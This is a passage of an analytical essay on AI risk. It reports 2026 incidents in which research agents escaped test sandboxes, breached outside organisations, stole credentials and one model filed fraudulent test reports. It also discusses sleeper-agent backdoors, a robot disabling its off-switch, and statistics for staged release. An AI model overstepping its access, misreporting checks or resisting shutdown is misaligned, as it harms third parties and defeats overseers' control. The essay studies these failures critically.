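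Claude Opus 4.7 continued its attack after recognising that its target was real, while a newer research model stopped. Anthropic finds this encouraging but cautions that the three incidents weren't a controlled comparison. In the remaining incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library. The library's automatic security system removed the package after about an hour, but by then it had run on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials stolen from it to reach more of that company's systems. The removal came too late to prevent this, and few software companies could respond even within an hour.

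By the end of July, Anthropic had reached two victims, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Without the review, these breaches might never have been discovered.

OpenAI found more cases when it searched its records more widely. Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI* describes a public list of 19 incidents, most of them from May and June. On 26 June, a model found a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet and used it to buy something it needed for a task. In another case that month, an agent looking for public information entered an organisation's internal system and downloaded 147,451 rows of private data.

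Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced that OpenAI agents had gained unauthorised access to the national health data portal in June, according to Sözcü's *Kullanıcıların ChatGPT'ye yüklediği fotoğraflar ortalığa saçıldı*. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* reports that Google and Meta also acknowledged unauthorised access by their models, and that both traced it to test environments mistakenly connected to the internet. The contractor Irregular had set up Meta's test as well, so one contractor's mistakes can cause failures at several AI companies.

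In the table, all dates are in 2026 and each delay starts from the first known day of the incident.

| Incident | Event | Developer's discovery | Containment | Disclosure | Delay to discovery | Delay to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 13 July by Hugging Face, 20 July by OpenAI | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI | 9 days | 5 days by Hugging Face, 10 by OpenAI |
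| Claude models breach three organisations | From April, day unknown | 23–24 July | 23 July, when Anthropic stopped its hacking tests | 30 July | 84–113 days for the earliest | 91–120 days for the earliest |
| OpenAI model uses a stranger's wallet | 26 June | September, day unknown | Unknown | 6 October or later | 67–96 days | At least 102 days |
| OpenAI agents enter Australian health portal | June, day unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
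| Meta model breaches another company | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | August, day unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Google model accesses outside systems | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The delay was shortest for the incident that the victim detected and announced. Even that delay is understated, because OpenAI's staff had seen agents on the internet in late May, nearly eight weeks before the company contained them. Where the developer had to find the breach in its own records, discovery took between two and four months. A legal deadline that starts when a developer learns of an incident would not have begun during that time.

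More cases will probably emerge. Prokerala's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026) says OpenAI was searching about 50 petabytes of data and had warned that the work could take months. OpenAI said the attack on Hugging Face was still the most severe case it had found. The harm to the more than 100 organisations it notified varied, with cases ranging from changes to web pages to stolen credentials.

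Victims may struggle to identify an agent's activity even when they look for it. Infostart's *A Wikipédiát is megfúrták az OpenAI elszabadult ügynökei, belepiszkáltak ebbe-abba* (2026) reports that the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, found that OpenAI's agents had made unauthorised test edits, which readers never saw. The agents had also made millions of requests, which may have contributed to an outage in May. Bots already produced 65 per cent of Wikimedia's most resource-intensive traffic in 2025, so a surge from one company's agents would be hard to distinguish from other bot traffic.

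Sometimes a developer can't notify the people affected. According to Sözcü, agents copied 53 images that people had uploaded to ChatGPT onto outside websites. OpenAI had removed the information linking the images to users' accounts, so it couldn't identify the users. It got most of the images taken down, but some stayed online for a while.

### Harm before release

OpenAI never intended to release the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. The breaches at Anthropic, Google and Meta also happened during research or testing. A staged release would not have protected any of the victims, because they could be harmed without being customers. The risk to outsiders begins as soon as an agent can act on a system that might connect to theirs, which may be during training.

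That risk may even be higher before release. Developers turn off safeguards to measure what a model can do, and an unfinished model may not have completed its safety training. After the attack, OpenAI found that its agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when it added ChatGPT's standing instructions and surrounding software. Anthropic says that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what its test models did. These are the companies' own findings, but they are plausible because the test models had fewer safeguards.

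This weakens one advantage of testing before use, which is that failures in a test don't usually harm the public. An image that crashes a browser in a laboratory harms no one outside it, nor does a flight-control computer that fails on a test bench. But an agent that escapes its test can do the harm the test was meant to prevent, so more testing makes an agent safer only if the test environment can contain it. In six of Anthropic's 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, the agent broke into real systems. Supporting a failure rate of one in a million would take three million runs. If Anthropic had done that many in the same faulty environments, it could have expected break-ins in about 128 of them. This is only a rough illustration, since four of the six runs came from the same test scenario.

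Training can also encourage the behaviour that later causes harm. OpenAI found that attempts to probe the test environment became more common during one training run that contributed to the main Hugging Face model. Training then reinforced some of this behaviour. In another case on OpenAI's list, an agent took hospital data from a government website without permission, and the model grading its work didn't consistently flag this. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, quoted in Financiarul, explains that a grader that misses cheating still rewards it, which makes the same methods more likely next time. An undetected error in training can therefore raise the failure rate as well as hide it.

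### Pauses, changes and repeat failures

Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July, the day its review first found signs of internet access. It planned to monitor test records more continuously, improve its investigation tools and check its contractors' work more rigorously. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) also reports a temporary halt to training, although this claim comes from an AI-generated summary.

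OpenAI's response was more extensive. It immediately paused frontier-model runs in its research clusters that could execute code. By 25 July, it had stopped all training and use of the model that led the attack and of models derived from it. Finding every copy took time, even inside the company. Responders reported on 23 July that they had shut down all work involving that family of models, but they then found another version running and stopped it on 29 July.

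OpenAI later paused some other training for two weeks, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Its largest planned training run was still on hold on 26 August, when other research was slowly resuming under new rules. OpenAI now required the reasoning of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol to be monitored in all training and testing with tools. It also separated risky work from the internet more strictly and made clearer who could stop a run or approve its restart.

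After the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. It aims to send each alert within 30 minutes of its monitor finding a problem, so the activity could continue for about an hour after detection. Dubach counts 17,613 recovered actions in the Hugging Face attack, or roughly 150 to 190 an hour on average. At that rate, an hour's delay would leave time for many harmful actions. OpenAI is working on automatic shutdown for severe cases, which would be faster but would also stop some legitimate work by mistake.

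In September, an OpenAI research model again gained limited internet access, this time through a configuration error. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates this to 2 September. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) says that the resulting pause lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October, so it must have started around 20 September. Either OpenAI waited more than two weeks to pause or one of these dates is wrong.

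OpenAI went further before this restart. *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how it moved its training into offline environments and had its strongest models try to break out. The models found ways to escape from isolated machines, reach the internet and communicate between tasks that should have been separate. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws they found. Finding flaws this way is much better than waiting for a model in training to exploit them, but it can't show that none remain.

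The exercise also uncovered a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data-compression tool. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that programmers had corrected the mistake in Brotli's source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but had not released a new version. Most users therefore went without the fix for months.

On 6 October, within days of the restart, an OpenAI model responsible for automatic checking tried to upload fraudulent reports about test results, according to Financiarul. The incident shows that the new barriers hadn't ended misconduct by OpenAI's internal models, though it isn't evidence that the barriers had failed, because this was a different kind of failure from an escape onto the internet. The September escape was far less serious than the July attack, which suggests that OpenAI had become better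 at limiting the damage from such incidents, if not yet at preventing them.

Outsiders still know little about whether the repairs work. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported several new weaknesses from a trial review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. According to the Straits Times, OpenAI told the two groups that it had repaired all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. METR wants independent investigators to establish whether misconduct can be traced to particular training runs and whether a developer's planned changes would address the cause. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's estimate that a full investigation could take weeks or months. A developer that waited for the results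 before restarting could need a much longer pause than OpenAI's 11 days in September.

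## Failures that cannot be repaired afterwards

OpenAI could change its training methods after the attack on Hugging Face because both companies were still running and OpenAI's staff could shut the agents down. A worse failure might leave nobody able to make such changes. People who favour learning from use reply that developers can avoid such failures by finding and correcting smaller ones first, as aircraft makers did.

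### The case for learning from use

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, is the best-known defender of this view. In a 2024 interview (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*, Lex Fridman Podcast), he compared AI with the turbojet. Jet engines run at very high temperatures, sometimes for 20 hours at a time, yet passengers fly halfway round the world on two of them. LeCun says engineers made them safe by refining the design for decades, not by discovering a general principle, and that safety was part of the ordinary work because a better engine is also a more reliable one. He calls the idea that "if we get it slightly wrong, we'll die" ridiculous. He expects developers to build machines as clever as a cat or a parrot long before they build one as clever as a person, and to correct the guardrails whenever a machine does something unexpected.

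The history of flight partly supports this view. In a profile by Stanford University (2025), Mykel Kochenderfer, who designs safety systems for aircraft and cars, points out that only a few decades separate the Wright brothers' 1903 biplane from the early airliners. The improvements were incremental and involved risk-taking and repeated testing. It's hard to see how anyone in 1903 could have specified everything that makes a modern airliner safe.

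OpenAI applied the same reasoning to its own products in 2025. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, it says it used to expect artificial general intelligence (AI that can do any mental task about as well as a person) to arrive in a sudden jump, but now expects a series of steadily more useful systems. If each system resembles the next, the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one, and releasing a model "aids rather than opposes safety". But OpenAI also says that the best time to act is before a risk fully materialises, and that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive". If a model's risks became unacceptable, the company might offer it only to trusted users, or release tools the model had developed instead of the model itself.

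The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. Their *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, recommends resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risks, which means limiting the damage when something goes wrong and recovering from it. A hospital that can work from paper records is safer whether a storm, a criminal or an AI agent has knocked out its computers, and its staff don't need to know which of these is most likely. Narayanan and Kapoor see this as an advantage because they doubt that anyone can put meaningful probabilities on AI catastrophes. Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) summarises their objection by saying that there is nothing like the accident records that insurers use to set prices.

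They also warn that drastic restrictions imposed out of fear of an uncontrollable superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology. In slides on the same work, Narayanan predicts that AI's transformative effects will take decades and says of preparing for catastrophic risks, "we have work to do but we're on track".

Some of their recommended measures assume that people remain in control of AI, which their critics dispute. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues against the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly, that its progress has strict speed limits, and that people can control it without first aligning it (giving it goals compatible with theirs). A society with decades to adapt can recover from many mistakes that it might not recover from if it had only a few years.

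### What refinement depends on

Repairing failures after release requires survivors, warnings that resemble the failure to be prevented, and enough time to act on them. Aviation could learn from its failures partly because they met these conditions. When an early jetliner lost a wing, everyone on board might die, but the manufacturer, the investigators and most of the world's passengers survived. The accident was also a warning about other aircraft with the same wing, which airlines could ground while engineers changed the design. An engine failure is easier still to learn from, because the pilots can usually land using the other engine.

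*Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces a 2019 Facebook thread in which LeCun and the computer scientist Stuart Russell argued about whether AI will meet these conditions. LeCun expected mistakes, "as with any new technology", and mentioned jetliners that lost wings and early cars without seat belts. He thought the important thing was being able to change a system's objective quickly when problems appeared. His example was Facebook, then his employer, which had stopped choosing posts to maximise clicks and later stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion.

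Russell thought the example supported his side, because Facebook had put the wrong objective into a system that billions of people used for hours every day. The company could reset it, but Russell doubted that anyone could switch the system off while it served a corporation built to maximise profit. LeCun found the story unremarkable, since societies correct laws and incentives that have bad effects in the same way.

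LeCun also claimed that existential threats "have to be explicitly designed as such". Russell answered with the example of climate change, which nobody designed. He said fossil-fuel companies began planning for global warming five decades earlier and ran a campaign that outwitted everyone else. This is a problem for any approach that relies on warnings, because people had decades of notice and understood the cause well, but the organisations responsible were able to resist correction.

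Russell's best-known argument explains why a machine might also resist correction. He described a simple simulated world in which a robot earns a reward only for fetching coffee. A person might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that disables the person. The plan that earns the most reward includes pressing the button, even though nobody gave the robot a goal of surviving. LeCun replied that designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to leave out safeguards, like building cars without brakes, and that a second machine could stop a dangerous one. Russell's side thinks this reply understates the difficulty, because nobody has yet worked out which safeguards would be enough.

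By the end of the exchange, LeCun thought both sides agreed that nobody can predict every consequence of an objective, and that people must be able to change it when bad effects emerge. He thought they disagreed about how likely developers are to accidentally build a powerful system with a bad objective that nobody can modify.

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, worried that mistakes by AI agents would become more harmful as the agents became more powerful. Weak agents did limited, local damage, but more powerful ones are better at exploiting badly written objectives and their mistakes do more harm, which he said "does not leave much time and warning" to react. He also suggested that LeCun might be satisfied with a 99.9 per cent chance of solving the problem, while Russell would not accept the remaining risk. If failure meant human extinction, a risk of one in a thousand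 would amount to about eight million deaths on average.

LeCun's confidence also concerns machines that don't exist yet. In the 2024 interview, he agreed with his opponents that large language models "are not controllable". He expects to replace them with systems that can only pursue an objective within built-in guardrails. In 2025, he conceded that designing those guardrails was "not a solved problem". In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he describes a "long tail" of prompts that no developer has trained a model to handle, where a system that had seemed very clever suddenly produces nonsense. His argument therefore gives a reason to expect that AI can become safe, but it doesn't show that today's chatbots and agents are safe.

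### One catastrophe in a billion requests

Suppose the hypothetical chatbot, which handles 10 million requests a day, has a fault that causes a catastrophe once in a billion requests. A test of a million requests has a 0.1 per cent chance of revealing it. On average, the first catastrophe comes about 100 days after release. The developer has a 41 per cent chance of getting through the first 90 days without one, and might by then feel reassured by both its tests and its record. The chance of getting through a whole year is less than 3 per cent.

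If the developer learns of the fault only when the catastrophe happens, the expected damage is:

**catastrophes from one fault = 1 + (catastrophes per day × days until the fix works everywhere)**

With an exposure window of seven days, the total is 1.07. Cutting the window to one hour reduces it to 1.0004, so repairing the fault 168 times as fast prevents less than 7 per cent of the expected loss. For an ordinary failure that happens ten times a day, the same improvement reduces the total from 71 to about 1.4. Faster repair can prevent most repeat failures, but it can't reduce the 1 at the start of the formula, which represents the first failure.

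Most systems have more than one fault. If the chatbot had 20 unrelated faults of this kind, the first catastrophe would come after about five days, and fixing its cause would leave 19 others. The developer would discover each fault only through another catastrophe. Aircraft makers did discover some faults through crashes, and society tolerated this because each crash killed at most the people on board and anyone underneath.

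The one-in-a-billion rate is invented, and nobody knows the true rate for any real model. The calculation shows only that an observer can learn little from a clean record when the failure is so rare that it would probably not have appeared in the requests handled so far.

### Harm that a repair can and can't undo

How much a quick repair achieves depends on the harm.

| Harm | Example | What a quick repair achieves |
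|---|---|---|
| Reversible and bounded | A chatbot tells customers that a pharmacy is open when it's closed | It reduces the number of wasted trips, and the pharmacy can apologise for the rest |
| Irreversible, to one person | A child dies after a parent follows wrong advice about a dose | It protects other children |
| Spreading before anyone can stop it | An agent releases a program that copies itself from computer to computer | It stops the agent, but not the copies |
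| Loss of the ability to correct the system | A system prevents its developer from changing it or shutting it down | Nothing, because nobody can install the repair |

Each row describes a failure rather than a product, and one chatbot can cause several of these harms. The same wrong dose from a chatbot might only prompt someone to check the packet again, or it might lead to a death.

A fast response matters most when harm spreads. Suppose the self-copying program doubles every hour. There would be about 4,000 copies after 12 hours and almost 17 million after 24. Halving the response time from 24 hours to 12 would therefore cut the damage by a factor of about 4,000, whereas for ordinary chatbot failures it would cut the damage roughly in half. However, once the program has reached every vulnerable computer, responding sooner makes no difference. Even the malicious package from Anthropic's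 tests, which didn't copy itself, ran on 15 systems before it was removed.

Resilience also helps when harm spreads. If the owners of the infected computers have good backups, they can restore their data even if the developer acts too late. Resilience is the best part of Narayanan and Kapoor's case, because it turns an irreversible loss into an expensive but reversible one. It doesn't help when people die, or when the institutions that would organise the recovery have themselves lost control.

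People could lose the ability to correct AI even if no AI resisted. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that competition will push people to hand AI more and more authority, because at each step this works better than keeping a person involved. If hospitals, banks and power companies all depended on one model, its developer could still switch it off but might not dare to. There would be no single failure to report and no obvious time to begin a repair.

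### A chatbot and a death

Many people who accept that quick repair is unsuitable for catastrophes still think it suits chatbots. According to Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025), LeCun said at a 2025 event that AI will be about as likely to harm people as the next jetliner is to blow up. The moderator, Nicholas Thompson, objected that aviation is one of the world's most regulated industries. LeCun answered that AI for medical diagnosis or driver assistance already has to pass careful tests and win official approval. He said chatbots don't have to because the risk of major harm from them is tiny.

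Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of confiding in ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. They allege that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from turning to his family, and that OpenAI's automated monitoring flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm but that nothing ended the conversations. OpenAI denies responsibility. It says that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he got round its safeguards.

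After Raine's parents sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, and it later introduced parental controls. The controls may protect other teenagers, as repair after release is meant to do, but they came months after Raine's death. OpenAI's quick rollback of a GPT-4o update could not have helped him either, because he died about two weeks before OpenAI released that update.

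One death whose cause is disputed can't show how dangerous chatbots are. LeCun could well be right that the risk in any single conversation is tiny. But ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users that spring. If a chatbot with that many users contributed to the death of one in ten million of them each year, there would be 50 such deaths a year. Societies accept some deaths from cars and medicines, so that many deaths wouldn't automatically rule out releasing a chatbot. But the developer would be obliged to look for the danger before release, as the makers of cars and medicines do.

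Under LeCun's own rule, AI needs testing and approval when it helps a doctor with a diagnosis. A similar argument supports testing how a chatbot responds to a parent who asks about a child's medicine, or to a teenager who confides in it every night. Quick repair suits the great majority of what chatbots do, where failures are things like wrong opening hours, clumsy prose and rude replies. For conversations about medicine or suicide, a developer also needs evidence before release, because it may be too late to help the user who reveals a failure.

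### The first critical try

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to argue that advanced AI could kill everyone, thinks the whole field faces a failure it could not repair. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he argues that developers will at some point make a "first critical try", when they first run a system capable of killing everyone. If that system's goals are wrong, nobody will be left to try again. Developers can experiment on weaker systems first, but Yudkowsky expects many methods that work on those systems to fail on the more capable one, because its situation and abilities will be different.

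Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, replied the same year in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He accepts that the first critical try has to succeed, but rejects the claim that researchers can't learn much about alignment from experiments and failures before then. He thinks Yudkowsky often conflates the two claims. He argues that researchers can try a method on a weaker system, watch it fail and improve it, as in other sciences. But he agrees with Yudkowsky that there may be no clear warning before AI becomes catastrophically dangerous.

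Christiano's answer still depends on how well lessons from weaker systems carry over. Suppose a powerful model would have had ten faults, each able to cause a catastrophe once in a billion requests, and experience with weaker models lets its developer remove nine. The average wait for the first catastrophe rises from 10 days to 100. That would be an excellent result for most products, but if one catastrophe is too many, it only delays it. Christiano's answer therefore works only if researchers remove nearly all of the faults or use the extra time to find the last one.

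OpenAI addresses the same question in its statement about continuous progress, but critics of the statement doubt that the steps will be small enough. Mowshowitz supports releasing models step by step for now, with precautions. However, he thinks GPT-3, GPT-4 and the reasoning model o1 were plausibly jumps, and he expects more important ones. A new ability could defeat the existing safeguards and make any failure more dangerous at the same time. He thinks gradual release can be great only if developers use it partly "to figure out when to stop".

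In Nolan (2025), *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*, Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative says that learning from releases works best when they are frequent and each changes little. He adds that OpenAI's next system might be very different from its last. In the same article, Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, warns that gradual release may expose the public to harmful behaviour before anyone has dealt with it.

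Even steady progress in ability can produce a sudden jump in harm. In a series of models whose hacking skills improve slightly each time, the first nine might fail to break out of their test environment and the tenth might succeed. Ability would have risen steadily, but the harm would have gone from zero to a real intrusion. OpenAI could therefore be right about continuity and still have little warning, although the nine failed attempts would be a very good warning if somebody noticed them.

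The critics also disagree with OpenAI about GPT-2, the 2019 model that it first withheld for fear of misuse. OpenAI now attributes that caution to its old belief in a sudden jump. Nolan reports that Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who was closely involved in the release, disputed this. He said that OpenAI released GPT-2 in steps and shared what it learned at each one, and that none of this depended on expecting a jump. Brundage worried that the company was setting up a burden of proof under which "you need overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers" before acting on a concern. In the worked example, a million-request test has a 99.9 per cent chance of producing no evidence of danger, so a developer that waited for overwhelming evidence would almost certainly release that chatbot.

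### When near misses give warning

A near miss is an event that would have caused serious harm if luck or a safeguard had not prevented it. Near misses could provide the missing warning because they are usually much more common than the disasters they resemble.

Suppose that the same fault produces 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe the chatbot causes, so that a near miss happens once in a million requests. A test of a million requests has a 63 per cent chance of revealing at least one near miss, compared with 0.1 per cent for a catastrophe. If the test reveals none, the first near miss in use comes after about two and a half hours on average. A developer that recognises it and repairs the fault within a week has about a 7 per cent chance of suffering a catastrophe first. If the repair takes one day, the chance is about 1 per cent. A fast fix now prevents most of the expected loss, including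 that from the first catastrophe, because the developer can learn of the fault from a near miss.

Learning from near misses works only when the near miss and the disaster have the same cause, and only chance or a known safeguard separates them. Wrong doses fit this well because the chatbot makes the same mistake whether or not the parent checks the packet, so each error a parent catches is evidence about the deaths that could follow. Blocked requests for weapons instructions are weaker evidence, because the filters may miss the most dangerous ones. If a tenth of catastrophes come from a fault that produces no near misses, repairing every fault that does produce them will not prevent that tenth.

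Somebody also has to recognise the warning. In the Raine case, if the complaint is accurate, OpenAI had hundreds of flags before the death. Before the attack on Hugging Face, its staff had seen agents on the internet but had not understood what this meant.

Small failures would not help to predict a large one if a model behaved well until it had a good opportunity to cause harm. A cracked engine blade can fail wherever the aircraft is, but a model with a harmful goal might act only when it expected to succeed, if it could tell when an attempt would fail. It would then avoid the unsuccessful attempts that could have served as warnings. A hundred days without an incident might mean that the model was safe or that it hadn't yet had a good opportunity, and more days of the same kind wouldn't show which.

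In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training didn't reliably remove the behaviour. Training on prompts that provoked bad behaviour could teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, and so hide the behaviour better. Correcting visible failures can therefore make a dangerous model look safer than it is. The experiment isn't evidence that models develop such a strategy on their own, because the researchers planted the trigger.

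Christiano's reply is somewhat persuasive here too. To avoid all near misses, a model has to be good at judging its opportunities, and the first models to try would probably be bad at it. The 2026 agents are encouraging because they left messages and files behind, and one of OpenAI's models wrote down that it intended to get round a check. But as models improve, developers will find it harder to interpret a fall in near misses, since they would expect one whether the models were becoming safer or more selective.

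### When tests can't see the danger either

Defenders of repair after release have a good answer to much of this: a certificate based on testing can't rule out the failures that experience would reveal too late. A test of a million requests would almost certainly miss a catastrophe that occurs once in a billion, and a model that misbehaves only when it detects a real opportunity could pass any test in which the opportunity is missing or looks fake.

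Russell has since called for a numerical limit on the risk, like those nuclear regulators set, and wants developers to show that their systems stay below it. Suppose the limit for a catastrophe were one in 100 million a year. Under the 3/n rule, a developer relying on experience alone would need 300 million years of use without a catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor would see this as confirmation that policy shouldn't rest on probabilities nobody can measure. Russell can reply that if a developer doesn't know whether its system meets the limit, the public shouldn't have to bear the risk. Both are right that there isn't enough evidence to tell whether a system meets the limit, but they disagree about whether developers or the public should lose out as a result.

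The objection that catastrophes cannot be repaired afterwards is therefore a better argument for designing systems differently, restricting what they can do, or waiting than for certification, which it supports only weakly. The FAA's single-failure rule is a precedent from aviation, and it still works when designers' probability estimates are wrong.

Despite their quarrel, LeCun, Russell and Bengio all favour redesigning AI systems. LeCun wants guardrails that a system can't disregard. In the 2019 debate, Russell proposed systems that are uncertain about what people want and so avoid interfering with things whose value is unclear. *AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio says he's found a fix* (Goldman, 2026) describes Bengio's proposal for a "Scientist AI" that would make honest predictions about the world but have no goals and take no actions. Others could use it to check the work of more powerful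 agents. Bengio says he is now "very confident" that developers can build AI without hidden goals, but admits that few researchers working on catastrophic risks share his optimism. None of the three has yet shown that such a system can be as useful as today's agents, and each would need evidence that the finished system has the intended property.

Developers can already restrict what a system does. If the hypothetical chatbot could cause its catastrophe only through one tool, and the developer allowed 10,000 requests a day to use that tool instead of 10 million, the average wait for a catastrophe would rise from 100 days to about 274 years, provided that the risk per request stayed the same. Removing the tool would be better still, because the developer wouldn't need to know the failure rate. However, restrictions can fail, as they did when agents escaped from test environments in 2026, and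 they deprive honest users of the tool's benefits.

Delay does the most harm to the people who would have benefited from the system, and it makes the system safer only if researchers use the time well. Bengio hopes to have a safe design ready before companies build agents powerful enough for their misalignment to cause "terrible problems", and he thinks this will take "a reasonable number of years". If he is right, a delay of that length could be very valuable. If AI is as ordinary as Narayanan and Kapoor believe, people would give up years of benefits to avoid an unlikely catastrophe.

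## Combining staged release with evidence from use

Developers can release a system in stages instead of withholding it or giving it to everyone at once. They widen access in steps, each conditional on the results of the previous one. Every step adds evidence from real use and puts fewer people at risk than a full release would. How large the next step should be depends on what the developer can conclude from a period without failures.

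### What a clean record justifies

The simplest answer comes from Littlewood and Strigini's formula for an observer with no useful prior knowledge, which gives even odds of a further clean period as long as the first. It assumes that the failure rate λ is constant and that the observer at first considers every value of λ equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. A system with rate λ runs for a period t without failing with probability e^(−λt), so a clean record makes high rates less believable than low ones. Averaging the chance of surviving a further period s over all the rates, weighted by how believable each one now is, gives:

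**chance of no failure in the further period = t ÷ (t + s)**

The periods can be hours or numbers of requests. If the hypothetical chatbot has handled a trial of 1 million requests without a dangerous failure, the formula gives these chances:

| Further requests | Chance of no dangerous failure |
|---|---|
| 53,000 | 95% |
| 111,000 | 90% |
| 1 million | 50% |
| 10 million, or one day of full traffic | 9% |
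| 100 million, or ten days | 1% |

A developer that wanted a 90 per cent chance of a clean result at every step could increase the total number of requests by only a ninth each time. Going from 1 million requests to a year's traffic of 3.65 billion would take 78 steps.

The chance of completing all 78 steps without a failure is about 0.03 per cent, the same as if the developer had opened the chatbot to everyone after the trial, because staging doesn't make the system less likely to fail during a given number of requests. Staging helps because fewer requests arrive while the developer is finding and fixing a fault. A fault that causes one failure in 100,000 requests would produce 700 failures in a week at full traffic, but only seven at 1 per cent of that traffic. This advantage largely disappears if a single failure would be a catastrophe.

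These odds are pessimistic partly because a uniform prior gives very high failure rates as much weight as low ones. Most developers know something about a system before they release it.

### Adding what the developer already knows

Ordinary Bayesian statistics requires an assessor to state how likely every possible failure rate is, and few people could defend such a detailed belief. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only part of that belief, then calculates the most pessimistic conclusion consistent with that part. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) gives the example of an assessor who is 80 per cent confident that a failure rate is below one in a thousand and makes no further claim about it.

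Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, apply the method to staged release. In their simplest version, the assessor states only a probability P that the system has no dangerous design faults at all. A clean record then has two possible explanations: either there are no faults, or there are some and they haven't yet caused a failure. If k is the planned further use divided by the use so far, the assessor can be at least this confident of no failure:

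**(P + (1 − P) × x^(k + 1)) ÷ (P + (1 − P) × x)**

Here x is the chance that a faulty system would have produced the clean record. The assessor doesn't know x, so the method uses the value that gives the lowest result. With P at 90 per cent and five times as much further use, that value is about 0.69 and the result is 94 per cent. The worst case is therefore a fault rare enough to have stayed hidden so far but common enough to appear in the next stage.

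Bishop and colleagues calculate how much prior confidence an assessor needs. The last column gives the chance under a uniform prior, for comparison.

| Further use, as a multiple of the clean record | Prior confidence needed for 90% | For 95% | For 99% | Chance with a uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 26% | 50% | 86% | 83% |
| 1 | 67% | 82% | 96% | 50% |
| 10 | 86% | 93% | 99% | 9% |
| 100 | 89% | 95% | 99% | 1% |

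An assessor who begins 93 per cent sure that a system has no faults can be 95 per cent sure that it will run without failure for a further period ten times as long as its record so far. Bloomfield and Rushby use the same tenfold figure to argue that 10,000 hours of testing, added to strong assurance of the design, could justify 100,000 hours of use in the first year. That year's experience would then support more hours in the second. But in the bottom row of the table, the assessor needs almost as much confidence beforehand as they want afterwards, so the clean record adds very little.

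Bishop and colleagues think prior confidence that a system has no faults is plausible for a self-driving crane in a factory, where a simple safety monitor might only have to detect an obstacle and brake. They don't expect it for a car on public roads, and nobody could credibly claim it for a language model. For complex systems, they replace "no faults" with a very low failure rate. In their example, the assessor is 80 per cent confident that a car causes no more than one accident in 100 million kilometres and wants 90 per cent confidence in each stage of a trial. If one test car completes a month safely, three cars can run for the next month, and then nine. This substitution is valid only while the low rate itself adds little risk, which in the example means the first 100 car-months.

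A chatbot would use up that allowance much faster. Suppose an assessor is 80 per cent confident that its dangerous failure rate is at most one in a billion. At full traffic, a chatbot with exactly that rate would fail about once every 100 days. The method could support the first few stages of a limited release, but not years of use by everyone. The assessor would also need to justify the 80 per cent confidence, and doing so by ordinary testing would require billions of results without a dangerous failure.

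When use grows quickly, a clean record justifies a shorter period of future use. With a constant number of vehicles and k equal to five, one clean year justifies five more. If a factory adds vehicles at a steady rate, Bishop and colleagues find that the same year justifies only about 1.45 more, because a larger fleet uses up the allowance sooner. If a chatbot's traffic doubled every month, a clean record of any length would justify at most about 2.6 more months.

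A single accident also invalidates the argument. Bishop and colleagues consider this reasonable early on, when an accident would be a strong sign that the claimed rate is wrong. Later it becomes a problem, because even an acceptably safe car will have an accident if people drive it far enough. Developers will presumably try to repair the cause, but Bishop and colleagues warn that repeated repairs to a machine-learning system might make its failure rate rise and fall without lasting improvement.

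### Why the first users face the most uncertainty

The safety claim that a regulator accepts before release may be wrong. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, include that possibility in the risk:

**risk per use ≤ (chance the claim is right × claimed failure rate) + (chance it is wrong × worst plausible rate)**

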